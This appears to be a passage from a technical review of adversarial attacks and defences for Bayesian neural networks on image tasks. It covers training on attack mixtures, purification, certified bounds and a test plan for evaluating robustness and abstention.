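In the random mixture, each training example gets plain Gaussian noise with probability 0.4, or a one-step attack on the cross-entropy, a margin loss or the entropy, each with probability 0.2. These attacks use a budget of 1, half the test budget. Accuracy under PGD is 70% with the mixture, only three points above the 67% from training with one noisy attack, and the latter figure varied by about six points between test sets. Noise therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy. The results include no model trained on noise alone, so they don't show how much the attacks contribute.

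Variety in the training attacks seems to matter more for uncertainty. Under the entropy attack, the model trained on the mixture has a negative log-likelihood of 0.43, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on the single noisy attack. But the mixture included a one-step version of the entropy attack. A fairer test of unfamiliar attacks comes from a BNN trained against a second network, which learns to generate harmful perturbations but never targets the entropy. This BNN kept 93% accuracy under the entropy attack and 60% under PGD. Half of its training images were clean, and without them its accuracy on clean images was only 59%.

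*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) connects training on random perturbations with training on worst-case ones. It replaces the single worst perturbation with a distribution over all perturbations within the budget. A parameter sets how strongly the distribution favours harmful perturbations. As the parameter grows, the distribution concentrates on the worst cases, and the method approaches ordinary adversarial training.

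Purification doesn't change training and treats each incoming image as an altered copy of an unknown clean one. The version in the tables weights training images by how probable the incoming image would be if each were the original, then averages the BNN's predictions for them. It gives more weight to posterior draws that explain the incoming image better. This version has the highest accuracy under PGD, but its predicted probabilities are poor even without an attack. It takes about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image instead of 1.6 milliseconds, with only five posterior draws and 100 training images.

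### When the model may abstain

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* then mixes equal numbers of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The attacker uses PGD+ on the digits to cause errors and raise their entropy, and lowers the entropy of the clothing images. The model rejects the half of the images with the highest entropy and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. This test is harder than the one by Feng and colleagues, who attacked only the out-of-distribution images.

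Purification had beaten the random mixture and the learned attacker under strong label attacks, but in this test both defences beat purification at every budget. Purification might be a reasonable choice for someone who needs only labels and can wait two seconds, but not for someone who relies on abstention.

The evidence comes from small networks tested only with gradient-based attacks. An evaluator would still need a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking. Testing a purification defence would also require an attack that follows the gradient through the purification step.

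### Earlier attempts, and whether they are Bayesian

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, also put a distribution on the attacker. Their method alternates between sampling weights $\theta$ given an attacked dataset $\tilde D$ and sampling an attacked dataset given the weights:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde D) \propto e^{-L(\tilde D;\theta)}\,p(\theta), \qquad p(\tilde D \mid \theta, D) \propto e^{+L(\tilde D;\theta) - \alpha\, c(\tilde D, D)} .$$

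Here $L$ is the loss, $c$ is the cost of altering the clean data $D$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that cost matters. Alternating in this way is called Gibbs sampling, and it produces draws from a joint distribution if there is one that has both conditionals. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer asked what that joint distribution was.

The 2025 framework proves that no joint distribution has both conditionals. Any joint distribution that yields the first has the form $e^{-L}\,p(\theta)\,g(\tilde D)$, so it makes low-loss datasets more probable for given weights, whereas the second conditional makes high-loss datasets more probable. To match the second, $g$ would have to contain $e^{2L}$, but $L$ depends on the weights and $g$ may not. The method may still produce robust networks, but its draws don't come from a posterior.

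In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) addressed a weakness in Adv-BNN, whose variational posterior covers a single mode. They trained several networks in parallel, with a term that pushes their weights apart, and treated them as posterior draws. A second term keeps the mutual information between label and weights the same for each image and its attacked copy. On STL-10 with an attack budget of 0.035, accuracy was 31.4% for Adv-BNN, 36.6% for the parallel networks with only the first term, and 48.2% with both terms.

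The attack averaged the gradients of the draws' losses, and that choice could matter a lot here. In a separate test, perturbations made for one network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the others still classified most of the images correctly. When networks disagree this much, their average loss can be far from the loss of their averaged prediction. Doan and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking with the gradient-free Square Attack, which left 61.3% accuracy, but an attack on the averaged prediction might still lower accuracy below 48.2%.

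The proof bounds the gap between the error rates on clean images and on the attacked images generated during training, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to every perturbation. The bound includes the mutual-information term with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ and is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where the term disappears, so only the experiment supports including the term.

The tables report only accuracy, although the method could affect uncertainty directly. If training equalises the mutual information of attacked and clean images, a detector based on it can't distinguish them. That is harmless when the model classifies the attacked images correctly, but on STL-10 it still misclassified more than half of them.

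Feng and colleagues argue that both methods are no longer Bayesian inference. Variational inference works because maximising its objective is equivalent to finding the closest approximation to the posterior given the training data. Replacing training images with attacked ones breaks that equivalence. Feng and colleagues make the same objection to Wicker and colleagues, who changed the likelihood to train BNNs with provable robustness.

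The 2025 framework answers by changing the model openly. It assumes that an attacker alters each training input and that the label then depends on the altered input. The likelihood of a label becomes

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x, \theta}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big],$$

and Bayes' rule gives a posterior for this new model. The assumption is a fiction, since the attacker doesn't decide which digit someone wrote, but the inference is valid once one accepts it.

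The experiments depart from this formula because the learned attacker also sees the true label. Suppose an attack on an image labelled "3" leaves the probability of "3" at 0.40, and an attack on the same image labelled "8" leaves the probability of "8" at 0.45. If these are the only two classes, the probabilities sum to 0.85 rather than 1, so they don't form a proper likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) avoids the problem by using generalised Bayesian inference, which reweights the prior by a chosen loss that need not come from a likelihood.

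The objection of Feng and colleagues is right about the original posterior, but it doesn't make these defences useless. Adversarial training changes what disagreement between the draws means, because the draws are now networks that resist a particular attacker as well as fit the data. The epistemic uncertainty therefore also depends on the attacker's budget, and a user has to test whether it still measures a lack of data.

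### What certified bounds guarantee

A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack has found. For a BNN, it may apply to single posterior draws or to the averaged prediction.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has an adversarial example near a given input. They estimate it by sampling networks, so the sampling error can be bounded. By Hoeffding's inequality, for example, 738 independent draws are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't cover mistakes in checking each network for adversarial examples, so the result also depends on how reliable those checks are.

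*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe at every input in a region. One of its methods, interval propagation, takes a box of weights (one interval per weight) and carries the intervals through all the layers to check whether the box is safe. For example, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and an input between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.9 and 2.2. The bound is the total posterior probability of the boxes shown to be safe.

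Large Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) are difficult to certify. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of each weight's mean contains 95% of the probability for one Gaussian weight, but only about 1% for 100 independent weights. Wider boxes contain more probability but give looser intervals. Wicker and colleagues therefore build the interval bound into training, and report the first non-trivial certificates for BNNs.

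The averaged label can be wrong even when most draws are safe. Suppose there are two classes, and 95% of the draws give the true class a probability of at least 0.51 under every perturbation, while the rest may give it zero. The true class's average probability could then fall to about 0.48, making the label wrong. If those 95% instead give it at least 0.8, the average can't fall below 0.76.

That stronger guarantee also limits the entropy. In a ten-class model, a true-class probability of at least 0.76 keeps the entropy below 1.08, so no allowed perturbation could make the model abstain at an entropy threshold of 1.1. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* treats the safety of single draws and the safety of the final decision as separate properties, and a user should check which one a certificate covers.

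Certified guarantees are limited mainly by their perturbation budgets. According to Feng and colleagues, they hold only for much smaller perturbations than standard attacks use, and Doan and colleagues say the same of the 2021 certificates. The certificates in the linear-regression paper instead bound a model's average loss on unseen data under attack, so they don't establish that any particular prediction is safe.

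### Seven recommendations

After finding the errors in earlier tests of BNNs, Feng and colleagues drew up this advice:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. If predictions are random, attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Check that the attack software doesn't apply softmax to probabilities.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and other random parts on.
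4. Watch the gradients during an attack on accuracy. They should never vanish.
5. Increase the budget to see whether the model breaks, and look for obfuscated gradients. If it still doesn't break, attack an ordinary network with weights from the posterior, or several fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for everything the model does, including its uncertainty estimates.

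The list should also include varying the number of posterior draws, because too few can make a BNN look robust.

Arnstad and colleagues (February 2026) report robustness under adversarial attacks in their abstract, but they did not follow the advice to run a strong attack on the averaged prediction. They used FGSM, which is not a strong attack, and ran it on each draw separately.

### A test plan for a model that abstains

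Take a BNN that reads handwritten digits and passes every image with a predictive entropy above 0.5 to a person. It can fail by misreading a digit, by being sure of the misreading, by refusing a digit that it could read, or by accepting a picture that isn't a digit. Each failure needs its own attack:

| Output | Objective for PGD | Draws per step | Result required with an unlimited budget | Score to report |
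|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Raise the loss of the averaged prediction | 10, then 20 and 40 | Every digit misread | Robust accuracy |
| Confident label | Raise that loss, then lower the entropy | 10, then 20 and 40 | Every digit misread with low entropy | Share of digits misread without abstaining |
| Decision to answer | Move the averaged probabilities towards an even split | 10, then 20 and 40 | Abstention on every digit | Share of readable digits still answered correctly |
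| Flag for foreign images | Lower the entropy | 20, then 40 and 80 | Every foreign image accepted | Share of foreign images accepted |

The evaluator sets the entropy threshold on clean images before any attack and doesn't change it afterwards. Feng and colleagues found ten draws per step sufficient for their networks, so ten is a sensible start. For foreign images, the evaluator starts with 20 because the draws tend to disagree more, which makes the gradient noisier. The evaluator doubles the number of draws until the score stops changing, then scores the final images with 100 new draws.

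To attack the decision to answer, PGD lowers $-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_c \log \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the averaged probability of digit $c$. This is the distribution attack with an even split across the digits as its target. It keeps a usable gradient when the model is very confident about a digit, whereas the gradient of the entropy is almost zero there. If the system uses mutual information instead of entropy to decide when to abstain, the last three attacks have to target mutual information.

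The unlimited-budget column is a check for masking. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a clear 7, a shoe with a clear digit, or any digit with a picture on which the model abstains, so an attack that fails with no limit is broken. The evaluator should also compare PGD with a single step, random noise, and a gradient-free search on the same objective. None of these should do more damage than PGD.

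Reporting the scores separately can reverse a choice between models. Suppose that under attack model A reads 5% of digits correctly, misreads 3% and abstains on the other 92%, while model B reads 40% correctly and misreads 55%. B has the higher robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers. A bank that reads cheques would prefer A because it misreads fewer digits, provided that the bank has enough staff to handle the digits A abstains on.

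With 40 steps per stage and the starting numbers of draws, the plan takes 1,600 forward and backward passes for each digit and 800 for each foreign image. Ten random restarts multiply both counts by ten. The evaluator should also run the plan on an ordinary network with the same architecture, using the entropy of its single set of probabilities. Without that comparison, the evaluator can't tell whether the posterior helped.
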